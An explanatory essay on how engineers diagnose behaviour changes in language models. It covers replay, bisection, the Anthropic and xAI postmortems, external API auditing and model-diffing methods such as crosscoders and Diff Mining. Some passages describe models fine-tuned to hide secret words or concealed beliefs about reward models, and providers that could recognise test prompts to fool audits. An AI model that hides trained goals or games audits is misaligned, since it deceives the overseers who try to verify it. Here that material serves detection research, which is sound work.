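All the models classified at least 99% of ordinary strings correctly, but they behaved very differently on strings where the rules disagree. The researchers tried to predict these differences from attention maps recorded only on ordinary strings. They looked for attention heads, the units that determine which tokens the model draws on, that separated positions where o(j) < c(j) from the rest. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the badly nested strings. Of all the models that rejected most of these strings, 68% had such a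 head.

The heads carry some information beyond a model's depth and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), two training settings that strongly influence which rule the model learns. Li and colleagues tested this by measuring how often a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen non-nesting one, where 0.5 is chance. On models it had not seen, a predictor using the training settings scored 0.95, and one using the heads scored 0.85. When the unseen models also had an unfamiliar combination of depth and weight decay, the predictor using the settings fell to 0.54, while the one using the heads still scored 0.73.

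The researchers next made every token attend equally to all earlier tokens. Models with one type of head became worse at rejecting badly nested strings, as one would expect if the head helped to apply the nesting rule, but models with the other type became better at it. The second type interfered with applying the rule, even though it was just as good a sign of the rule as the first.

In a second experiment, 79 models learned to turn English statements into questions, and a particular kind of attention head was again associated with the more sophisticated of two rules. Removing these heads changed the models' use of that rule by less than a percentage point on average. The prediction was also less impressive than in the first experiment. Of the models with such a head, 76% followed the rule, but the reported figures imply that about two-thirds of all 79 models did (roughly 45 of the 59 with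 the head and 8 of the 20 without it).

The parentheses experiment also gives a reason for caution when an intervention seems to have little effect. Flattening the attention lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, but had large effects on the unfamiliar ones. An engineer who tested only ordinary strings would probably have concluded that the attention patterns did not matter.

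I think it is reasonable to use internal patterns as a warning. A company that has many past models could learn which patterns tend to go with failures on unusual inputs, and test a new version more thoroughly if it shows one of them. Whether this works for large models is unknown. The experiments used simple artificial tasks, and the researchers knew in advance which two rules to look for.

Prediction helps less to explain a past change, because the operator already knows how the system behaves. It can still suggest which rule each version follows. If the earlier version applied the nesting rule and the changed one only counts brackets, that would explain why the network now makes errors on strings like )( but not on others, and engineers could test this explanation on more such strings. It would not explain why the rule changed, and it could mislead engineers who try to repair the network.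 If they noticed that the changed version had lost a head of the second type and restored it, they might make the errors worse.

The correlation also came from comparing hundreds of models trained on the same task. A company investigating a behaviour change often has only two versions to compare. If one has both the head and the good behaviour while the other has neither, thousands of other internal differences will be equally consistent with the change.

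## Experiments on the running system

Engineers who compare two versions of a system usually find many differences in the activations and the release notes. To find out which ones matter, they can change one part of the system at a time and compare the outputs. This works even if nobody understands what happens inside the network.

### Replay

In a replay, engineers run the same stored inputs through two versions of a system that differ only in the part they want to test. Because the inputs are the same, a shift in users can't explain a difference in the outputs.

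Matching the conditions is difficult because an unchanged model can answer the same prompt differently, even at temperature zero. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a large open model answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. It produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". These counts imply that two runs of the unchanged model would produce different texts at least 92% of the time.

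Thinking Machines Lab found that the answers differ because the batch size varies with the load on the server. The routines in a language model normally add numbers in a fixed order for a given batch size, but that order can change when the batch size does. People often blame the many cores of a graphics chip instead, because they may finish their work in an unpredictable order. When the researchers used routines that keep the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the new routines took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding such routines to an open-source engine. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that fixing the random seed makes the sampling repeatable but does not control the batch.

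Engineers who lack these routines can first replay the same test cases twice through the old version and compare the results. If 4% of the cases switch between right and wrong when nothing has changed, a 5% switch rate for the new version is weak evidence of a change. Even a perfectly repeatable replay may never reveal a fault that appears only at certain batch sizes.

### Rollback and random assignment

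A rollback restores the earlier version for everybody. It is often the quickest repair, but as an experiment it compares two periods, and something else may have changed between them. OpenAI, for example, edited GPT-4o's system prompt hours before rolling the model back. Switching back and forth between versions gives better evidence. Suppose engineers choose four days out of eight at random for the new version and run the old one on the other four. If the four days with the new version have the most errors, luck is an unlikely explanation, because the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 70.

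A randomised A/B test runs both versions on the same days. The engineers have to decide whether to randomise requests, conversations or users. If a fault builds up over a conversation, randomising single requests would expose most conversations to both versions and make the difference between them harder to detect. Randomising users avoids this, but the test then needs many users, because one person's requests resemble each other.

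### Bisection

Companies often release many changes before anyone notices a problem. Suppose 64 changes separate a working version from a faulty one, and number 23 caused the fault. The engineers test a version with only the first 32 changes. It fails, so the faulty change is among those 32. A version with the first 16 works, which leaves numbers 17 to 32. The version with 24 changes fails, the versions with 20 and 22 work, and the one with 23 fails. The engineers have found the faulty change in six tests, because each test halves the number of changes left to check. In general, n changes take about log₂ n tests, so a thousand changes would take ten.

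This method, called bisection, assumes that every version before the faulty change works and all later versions fail. Interactions between changes can make the result misleading. If changes 10 and 40 do harm only together, bisection identifies 40 but not 10. The engineers can find 10 by keeping 40 installed and searching the first 39 changes, which takes up to six more tests. If 10 and 40 are each enough to cause the fault, bisection identifies 10, and the fault remains after the engineers repair that change. Suppose instead that change 10 is faulty, change 20 happens to mask the fault, and change 50 removes change 20. The version with 32 changes works, so the search moves to the later ones and ends at 50, which may contain no error.

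Intermittent faults are also difficult because a faulty version can pass a test by luck. If a fault appears in only 5% of test runs, a faulty version will usually pass a single run. It takes 90 runs at each step to bring the chance of missing the fault below 1%, or 540 runs for all six steps. A single miss can lead the engineers to the wrong change. If the version with 32 changes is faulty but passes, they will look only at numbers 33 to 64. If they then test carefully, every later version will fail and they will blame number 33, which did not cause the fault. They should therefore retest the version with 32 changes many times before they accept a pass.

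Bisection also needs one well-defined symptom. If three changes harm three different groups of users, complaints may be high for many versions, each time for a different reason. A test that covers only one group's requests would detect only that group's fault.

A search through a list of changes can be inconclusive. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI investigated complaints that its programming assistant, Codex, had got worse. The team tested every version of the command-line program from 0.40 onwards, as well as two months of prompt changes, and found no regression. It also compared the tokens that reached the engine across months of software versions. The only difference was two extra newline characters, which the team judged harmless. The team found no single large cause, but it did find smaller problems, including slightly worse results on some older hardware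 and a sampling bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

An outside developer later reported a fault that the investigation had missed. According to Fitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, version 0.43 introduced the fault on 1 October 2025. It gave programs started by Codex different settings from those in the user's shell. The fault appeared only in release builds on some set-ups. OpenAI's tests covered version 0.43, but presumably not on a set-up that triggered the fault.

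### Removing instructions line by line

When the suspected change is a block of instructions, engineers can remove one line at a time and measure the effect, which is a form of ablation. xAI did this after Grok's hateful replies in July 2025. In its statement, which Willison reproduces, the company identifies three lines. The first was about matching the tone of a post, the second described Grok as not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and the third was an instruction to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

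The statement gives no rates of hateful replies with and without each line, so readers can't tell whether each line did harm alone or only alongside the others. Removing a line also shortens the prompt, which could itself affect the answers. Engineers can control for this by replacing the line with a harmless one of similar length.

### Anthropic's faults of August 2025

Anthropic's two postmortems describe cases in which several faults overlapped. In the first, users began complaining about Claude's answers in early August 2025. Anthropic eventually found three faults in the software and hardware that serve the model.

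On 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model started going to servers meant for an upcoming version with room for a million tokens of input. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent more short requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. Routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-ups would probably go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted, while others saw no problem. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with the load-balancing change. Undoing that change would have removed most of the misrouting but left the original 0.8%.

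On 25 August, a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips began to corrupt some answers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so a few people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and others got obvious syntax errors in code. Such odd symptoms greatly narrow the search for a cause, because misrouting to another server running the same model would not normally produce them. Anthropic rolled the setting back on 2 September.

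The third fault was in the code that picks the most likely tokens. It had been there for months before it caused the trouble in August.

1. Claude's models compute token probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler for the TPUs converts some operations to 32 bits for speed. Operations that should have agreed on the most likely token could therefore disagree, and the token sometimes dropped out. As a simplified illustration, suppose one operation finds that the highest probability is 0.4012, and another keeps only tokens that reach this value but reads the same probability as 0.40. The best token then fails the test.
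2. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the top token occasionally disappeared at temperature zero, and added a workaround.
3. In August 2025, engineers traced the problem to the mismatch in precision. They rewrote the sampling code to fix it and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary. (The postmortem dates the release to 25 August in one place and 26 August in another.)
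4. The workaround had also been masking a fault in a different operation, approximate top-k, which finds the most likely tokens quickly. It was supposed to make small errors only among the least likely candidates. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, it sometimes returned completely wrong results and could drop the best token.
5. With the workaround gone, these errors reached users.

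A rollback would have restored the workaround and stopped the errors whether the new sampling code was faulty or had only exposed an older fault, so it could not have shown which was true. Anthropic's engineers settled the question by reproducing the top-k fault in a small separate program, which gave correct results on ordinary processors. The fault had been very hard to isolate because it came and went depending on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on.

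The evidence that the fault affected users varies by model. Anthropic confirmed that it affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled that model back on 4 September. For Opus 3, Anthropic had user reports consistent with the fault and rolled the model back on 12 September. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 despite an extensive investigation, but rolled that model back as a precaution. Failing to reproduce an intermittent fault doesn't show that it is absent. Even 3,000 clean runs would rule out only failure rates above about 0.1%, and only under the conditions of the test. Misrouting and corrupted output had also affected Sonnet 4, so its users' complaints are poor evidence of whether this fault was present.

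Anthropic gives several reasons why its usual checks missed these problems. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its test scores didn't show the damage. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made it harder to find examples to replay.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

The complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 also had three causes. The first was a change to the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks. Anthropic lowered it from high to medium on 4 March because long pauses made the program look frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much less delay. Users could switch back, but most kept the default, and Anthropic restored high as the default on 7 April.

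On 26 March, Anthropic released a change that was meant to delete Claude's older reasoning once when a session resumed after an hour's break, to make resuming cheaper. A bug made the program repeat the deletion on every later turn, keeping only the latest block of reasoning. Claude kept editing files, but increasingly without the reasoning behind its earlier choices, so it seemed forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

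On 16 April, along with the new Opus 4.7 model, Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss in performance. Engineers later investigated by removing lines from the system prompt and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

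Between 4 March and 20 April, at least one of the three changes was active on every day except 11 to 15 April. Some users therefore had a reason to complain almost all the time, and although their reasons differed, the complaints together looked like one long decline. A user who had set the effort to high and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing until 16 April. Restoring high effort on 7 April couldn't have stopped the complaints, because the deletion bug ran for three more days.

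The deletion bug passed code reviews and automated tests, and employees who used the product did not catch it. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to find. One, on how messages queue, ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displays reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers could test the public version and still see nothing wrong. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week. InfoQ also attributes the delay to staff using different builds from the public.

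Meanwhile, Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip maker AMD, suspected a different cause. She analysed 6,852 session files and saw Claude reading less before it edited code. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that she found a strong correlation between the decline and a feature that hid the model's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that the feature changed only the display and that users could turn it off. The lower effort setting could have produced the same correlation if it reached users at about the same time. Running the same tasks with the feature on and off would test directly whether it caused the decline. The test would be worth doing despite Cherny's assurance, because a change to the display of reasoning did affect the deletion bug, although Anthropic doesn't say whether it was the same feature.

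Other outside measurements differed widely. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) cites a security firm that measured a 47% drop in Claude's code quality. Another firm found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of its coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. These figures measure different things, and neither isolates one of the three changes. InfoQ also mentions a user who said the brevity instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic withdrew them, and who got better results with a script to counter five bad habits. The script changed several things at once and there was no control, though InfoQ treats the user's account as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis.

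Anthropic wrote both postmortems. It had little reason to invent embarrassing mistakes, so its admissions are fairly credible, but outsiders can't check whether it listed every mistake. Nolan reports widespread speculation that Anthropic was saving computing power, while the company says it never deliberately degrades its models. The table compares the evidence for each change.

| Change | What monitoring supplied | What an experiment supplied | What stayed uncertain |
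|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Complaints and the share of requests affected | No published comparison of the two kinds of server | How much worse the misrouted answers were |
| Corrupted output | Foreign characters and syntax errors | A rollback | How many answers it affected |
| Top-k fault | Signs of trouble in Haiku 3.5, and reports about Opus 3 | A small program that reproduced the fault | Whether it affected Sonnet 4 |
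| Lower effort | Complaints that Claude seemed less intelligent | Internal tests of effort levels, without published scores | Its share of the complaints |
| Deleted reasoning | Reports of forgetfulness and of usage limits running out early | Confirmation of the bug after delayed reproduction | Whether it explains the usage limits, as Anthropic believes |
| Brevity instruction | No loss in the original tests | A 3% drop when engineers tested individual lines | The number and size of the tests, and the role of other prompt changes |

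The 3% figure would be more convincing if Anthropic had published those details, since one bad result among many tests can be due to chance. A drop in both models makes chance a less likely explanation. Anthropic also writes that the instruction did harm "in combination with other prompt changes", so removing it from a different prompt might have had a different effect.

### What outsiders can test

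Customers can experiment with their own requests, even though they can't roll back a company's servers. In March 2026, a Claude Code user could have run the same tasks several times at medium and high effort. Running them through the API as well would have helped distinguish a fault in Claude Code from one in the model.

To find out whether a service has changed, a user can save some fixed prompts, collect several answers to each, and repeat this later. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for comparing the two sets. It counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token or character, and then computes

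distance = A(old, old) + A(new, new) − 2 × A(old, new),

where A is the average number of matches between two answers from the sets in brackets. If two old answers match at 20 positions on average, two new ones also at 20, and an old and a new one at 17, the distance is 20 + 20 − 34 = 6. If nothing has changed, it should be about 0. To see whether 6 could be luck, the user shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and checks how often the distance is at least as large.

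With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, a test used by Gao and colleagues typically detected changes such as lower-precision weights 77% of the time. In the summer of 2024, they applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Using a model's continuations of Wikipedia passages, the test also detected fine-tuning on computer code, so the kind of prompt that reveals a change may be a poor guide to what changed.

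A cheaper method looks for prompts on which two tokens are tied for first place at temperature zero. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* shows that even a tiny change to the weights tends to break such a tie, after which the model always gives the same token. If both tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model gives the same one three times in a row with probability 1/4. The chance that this happens on each of five such prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand. The researchers monitored 53 services in this way for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed that in one of them the provider, Together AI, had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to an entirely different one.

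Users have a better reference if a model's weights are public. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares a service's answers with those of an authentic copy that the user runs locally. *DiFR* (2025) makes the comparison stricter by using the same random seed for both, which removes most of the randomness from sampling. Neither method works for a closed model such as Claude, where the only reference is the model's earlier answers, which a customer can't collect after an update.

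Faults that affect only some requests are hard to detect from outside. The distance used by Gao and colleagues shrinks with the square of the affected share. If 16% of requests were affected, as at the peak of Anthropic's misrouting, the distance would be 2.6% of what it would be if all of them were. At 0.8% of requests, it would be less than 0.01%. Sticky routing could also have sent all of one tester's requests to a good server and all of another's to a bad one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could mix two models on purpose, or recognise test prompts and answer them with the right model.

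Even when monitoring clearly detects a change, it rarely reveals the cause. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports 37 suspected changes. In one case, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which probably points to the software that converts between tokens and text. Most of the 37 had no such clue. The researchers asked providers about some of the earlier changes. Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

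## Comparing a network with its earlier version

Providers that won't explain a change to outsiders often still have the earlier version's weights, so their own engineers can compare the two versions directly. If the wethe weight files are identical, something else must have caused the change, such as the instructions, the inputs or the serving software. If they differ, billions of numbers may have changed, and the engineers need a way to reduce these to something a person can read. Researchers call this model diffing, after the tools that show programmers which lines of code have changed.

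### What one version cannot show

The table gives invented figures for a medical chatbot that has stopped telling people with urgent symptoms to go to hospital. Its developers had fine-tuned it on medical conversations, some of which contained bad advice. The control version was fine-tuned on the same conversations, but with the bad advice replaced by good advice. Each number is a feature's average strength on messages that describe urgent symptoms.

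| Feature | Earlier version | Changed version | Control version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home remedies | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Clinical terms | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Reassurance | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Emergency services | 3.0 | 0.1 | 3.0 |

Home remedies was just as active in the earlier version, so it can't explain the change on its own, while emergency services was active then and is now almost inactive. An engineer who saw only the changed version would put home remedies at the top of her list of possible causes and probably leave out emergency services.

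Better tools for analysing the changed version would not help, because the same network, with the same activations, could have come from an earlier version in which the "home remedies" feature was weak or from one in which it was strong. Ciaperoni and colleagues call this explanatory underdetermination. In their fine-tuned medical model, eight of the 20 features that had changed most had become weaker, and none of those eight was among the 20 most active features afterwards. The two features that fine-tuning had introduced were the most active, but the activations after fine-tuning did not show that these features were new.

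Engineers probably have some idea of what the earlier version was like. If pirate slang were the most active feature on medical questions, they would rightly suspect that it was new, because ordinary chatbots don't have it. This is a rough comparison with a typical network. It works for strange features, but engineers won't notice that a feature is missing unless they think to look for it.

### What a valid comparison needs

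Both versions have to process the same text, including the same answers. If each version processes the answers it generated, the activations will differ partly because the text is different.

The comparison also needs one set of features for both versions. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that large SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features. An engineer who trained a separate SAE for each version could therefore conclude that most of the features had been replaced when the network had not changed. Ciaperoni and colleagues avoided this by training one SAE on activations from both versions. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method, which is to train the SAE on the earlier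 version alone and apply it to both. However, that SAE may have no feature for a concept that only the changed version represents.

Clinical terms rose as much in the table's control version as in the changed version. Medical training of any kind seems to have that effect, so the rise alone can't explain why only the changed version gives bad advice. That leaves reassurance and emergency services to investigate. Ciaperoni and colleagues made a control of this kind by fine-tuning the same model on correct advice, and the control's rate of urgent-care recommendations did not change significantly.

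Training a second large model is expensive. Barez and colleagues describe a cheaper check in which researchers continue training an SAE in stages. They train it first on the earlier version's activations on the fine-tuning data, then on the changed version's activations on ordinary text, and finally on the changed version's activations on the fine-tuning data. Only features that first appear in the last stage are likely to come from the fine-tuning. This helps rule out features that reflect the new text rather than the new weights, but it doesn't show which part of the training data was responsible.

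### Similarity layer by layer

Engineers can start by finding out which layers changed most. A common measure is linear centred kernel alignment, or linear CKA. They run the same prompts through both versions and record the activations of one layer in two tables, X and Y, with a row for each prompt and a column for each activation. After subtracting each column's average, they compute

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

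where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if the two tables are the same apart from a rotation and a change of overall scale, and 0 if they have no linear relation. Roughly, it measures whether prompts that are close together in one version are also close together in the other.

In the fine-tuned medical model, the similarity was lowest at the third-to-last layer. Paraphrasing the prompts or repeating the fine-tuning with other random seeds gave almost the same profile across layers, so the location probably did not depend on the particular wording or seed.

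CKA can miss a small change that matters a great deal. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated activations, one that encodes the topic of a message, with a variance of 100, and one that encodes its urgency, with a variance of 1. If an update sets the urgency activation to zero, then

CKA = 100² / (√(100² + 1²) × 100) ≈ 0.99995.

The later layers can no longer use these activations to distinguish urgent messages from others, yet the CKA score has barely changed. CKA can also drop sharply without any change in the behaviour in question. Engineers need features to identify what has changed within a layer, because CKA does not show this.

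### Crosscoders

With a shared SAE, engineers can subtract each feature's average strength in the earlier version from its average in the changed one, as in the table above, and rank the features by the difference. A crosscoder, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, goes further by learning features for both networks together. It rewrites the activations of the two versions as

h_earlier ≈ b_earlier + f₁u₁ + f₂u₂ + …

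h_changed ≈ b_changed + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

The strengths f₁, f₂ and so on are the same in both lines, but each feature has one direction for the earlier version (u) and another for the changed one (v). If a concept matters only to the changed version, the crosscoder has no use for the corresponding u, and its length should shrink to zero. Researchers therefore label features by their relative decoder norm,

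R = ‖v‖ / (‖u‖ + ‖v‖),

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. A value near 0.5 suggests a shared feature, a value near 1 one that is specific to the changed version, and a value near 0 one that is specific to the earlier version.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that many of these labels can be wrong. They used a variant of R to compare Google's small Gemma 2 2B model before and after it was trained as a chatbot. They called a feature "chat-only" if its u was at most a fifth as long as its v.

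The mistakes come from the penalty that the original crosscoder uses to keep most strengths at zero. During training it adds

λ × Σ f × (‖u‖ + ‖v‖)

to the reconstruction error, where the sum runs over all features and λ sets how strict the penalty is. This can create false chat-only features in two ways.

The penalty can erase a weak direction, which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage. For example, suppose a feature with strength 1 has a direction of length 0.25 in the earlier version and length 1 in the changed version. For a true length a, the crosscoder learns the length m that minimises (a − m)² + λm, which is a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.6, the changed version's direction v gets length 0.7 and the earlier version's direction u gets length 0. The feature then has R = 1, as if it were absent from the earlier version, although the true lengths give R = 0.8.

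The crosscoder can also split one shared concept into two features, which Minder and colleagues call latent decoupling. Suppose the concept has length 1 in both versions. A single shared feature of strength 1 incurs a penalty of λ × (1 + 1) = 2λ. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature that are active on the same text also incur a total penalty of 2λ, so the penalty does not favour the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with directions that matched exactly.

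To detect false labels, they measured how well a supposedly chat-only feature explains the earlier version's activations. They looked for the multiple β of the feature's contribution fv that best fits the activations h over many inputs,

β = the value that minimises Σ ‖β f v − h‖²,

and computed it once for each version. The ratio β_earlier / β_changed should be close to 0 for a feature that is specific to the changed version and close to 1 for one that is equally present in both. In the shrinkage example it would be 0.25, which gives the mistake away. The original crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, and most of them failed a more detailed form of this test.

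Replacing the penalty with a method called BatchTopK solved much of the problem. BatchTopK keeps a fixed number of the largest feature contributions in each batch and sets the rest to zero. It does not directly penalise the length of u, and splitting a concept into two features uses up two of the allowed contributions instead of one. Most of the features labelled chat-only in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed the test.

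The team also checked whether the labels pick out features that affect the output. They added features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the chatbot's remaining layers and measured how much this narrowed the gap between the resulting token probabilities and the chatbot's. They took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the most chat-specific norms and split them in half by how chat-specific the norms were. Near the start of an answer, adding the more chat-specific half closed 50% of the gap, compared with 6% for the other half. With the original crosscoder, the more chat-specific half did no better than the other.

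Even with accurate labels, a crosscoder can't distinguish a newly learned concept from an old one that now responds to different inputs, as Minder and colleagues note. Barez and colleagues add that fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a concept, which makes an old concept look new. They recommend treating a feature's apparent exclusivity to one version of the network as a hypothesis.

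### Changes that a crosscoder misses

A crosscoder can also overlook a real difference. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction, and features that both versions use all the time contribute far more to this than a small change that affects only a few inputs. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a term that rewards the crosscoder for reproducing the difference between the versions:

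‖(h_changed − h_earlier) − Σ f × (v − u)‖².

The researchers treated a fifth of the features as shared and left them out of this sum, so the rest had to account for the difference between the versions. To make the differences easier to find, they collected answers to 200,000 prompts, half from the earlier version and half from the changed one, and ran every answer through both versions.

The researchers tested the method on ten models with between one and nine billion weights, each fine-tuned to have one particular behaviour, such as believing a false fact or hiding a secret word. For each model, they took the three features most specific to the fine-tuned version and steered with them, adding or subtracting the feature's direction while the model ran. They found features that changed the behaviour in all ten models, while existing crosscoders found none with comparable effects. The researchers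 knew which behaviour to look for in each case, which makes a relevant feature much easier to recognise than it would be after an unexplained change.

### Networks with different architectures

A provider may replace a model with a different one. The two networks can then have different numbers of activations and split text into different tokens, so engineers can't subtract one set of activations from the other. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) handles this by matching up stretches of text and giving the crosscoder a separate encoder for each network. It also reserves some features for each network by fixing the other network's direction for those features at zero.

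Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested reserving features on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of two simulated networks. This helped the crosscoder find more of the 102, but it generally also produced more false positives. They accept the extra false positives because an auditor can discard a false lead but can't investigate a feature the crosscoder misses.

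They then compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. One feature specific to Qwen controlled how closely its answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one specific to Llama produced claims of American superiority. Steering with each feature strongly affected the model it came from and had almost no effect on the other. In another comparison, they found a feature that made OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B refuse requests for copyrighted text. They hadn't known of this difference beforehand, so the method can find differences that nobody thought to test for.

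Most of the supposedly exclusive features, however, did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also varied between training runs. The party-alignment feature appeared in all five runs, the American-superiority feature in four, and narrower features, such as one about Taiwan, in only two or three. Failing to find a feature in a single run is therefore weak evidence that the networks don't differ in that respect. In preliminary tests, the method also had trouble comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version, which is the comparison engineers usually need after an update.

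### The same mechanisms at different times

Two versions may have the same features and still behave differently because they use those features at different times. Venhoff and colleagues examined this in models trained to reason step by step. For each of nine pairs of models, they sorted the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result, and found a direction for each category that would make the base model reason that way.

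Next they built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text. Whenever the reasoning model would have chosen a different token, the reasoning model's activations determined which direction to add to the base model's activations. The hybrid closed about 76% of the gap in mathematics scores between the base and reasoning models for the four reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, and about 11% for the four trained on another model's written solutions.

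Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. If so, a list of new features would miss most of what changed in such a model. But the 76% may overstate the base model's abilities, because the reasoning model still determined where to intervene. The 11% could mean either that training created new mechanisms or that the team's directions failed to reproduce existing ones.

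### Comparing what the versions write

Engineers can also give both versions the same prompts and ask another language model to describe how the answers differ. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,000 prompts from real conversations. A language model noted the differences between each pair of answers, software grouped similar notes, and a language model summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "this version uses more tables".

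A language model then judged each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. A hypothesis's frequency is the share of prompts on which the behaviour appears more strongly in one version's answer than in the other's. Its accuracy is the share of those cases in which it correctly predicts which version shows the behaviour more strongly. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the hypothesis that it gives harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of the 500 prompts). A dashboard that averaged over all conversations could easily miss such a change.

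Kempf and colleagues found this method about as accurate as one based on an SAE. The SAE method also compared only outputs, so this result doesn't show that outputs reveal as much as activations. It ran the answers through a third model and looked for features that were active more often on one version's text. The two methods differed mainly in how general their hypotheses were. When Kempf and colleagues compared two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model reported more use of tables, while the SAE method reported more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters used to draw tables. A direct count found tables in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's.

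Both methods failed on a model fine-tuned to assume that its user was a woman. They instead detected that its answers were shorter, less detailed and sometimes repetitive. These were real side effects of the fine-tuning, but they would not have helped an engineer find the hidden assumption. The assumption never appeared explicitly in the answers to these prompts, and few of the prompts gave it an opportunity to.

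### Diff Mining

The probabilities behind an answer contain more information than the answer itself. If an update makes the token "chocolate" a hundred times as likely in some context, from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the token will still almost never appear. But its logit, the raw score that the network converts into a probability, rises by about 4.6 (ln 100) if the other logits stay roughly the same.

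Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, search for such increases in ordinary web text. For each token v and context x, they compute

Δ(v, x) = logit_changed(v, x) − logit_earlier(v, x).

The suggested settings use the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 texts. At each position, the software records the 100 tokens whose scores rose most. It then lists the 100 tokens it recorded most often.

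One test used a version of Llama with 70 billion weights. Researchers had trained it to act on 52 odd beliefs about what AI scoring systems prefer, for example that they like recipes with chocolate, and then trained it to hide these beliefs. The list contained tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. When the test used Spanish or multilingual text instead of English, the list also contained names of colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

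The method suggests topics rather than behaviours. Somebody who sees "chocolate" on the list still has to work out that the model adds it to unsuitable recipes. Kocher and colleagues also matched the tokens against a known list of beliefs, some as broad as discussions of technology, so a few of the matches may be luck. In a separate test, however, a GPT-5 agent that could question both versions identified the subject of the fine-tuning better when it also had the token list. This held even when the training data contained twice as much unrelated text as relevant text.

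### Shortening the list

All these methods find differences, but an update usually makes many that are unrelated to the behaviour under investigation. Ranking them by size doesn't reliably identify the relevant ones, as the urgency example showed. It is better to compare prompts on which the behaviour changed with similar prompts on which it stayed the same. If the reassurance feature rises by 2.0 on messages that the chatbot now handles badly and by 0.1 on the rest, it is a stronger candidate for the cause than a feature that rises by 2.0 on both. But a confounder earlier in the network could still cause both the rise in reassurance and the bad advice.

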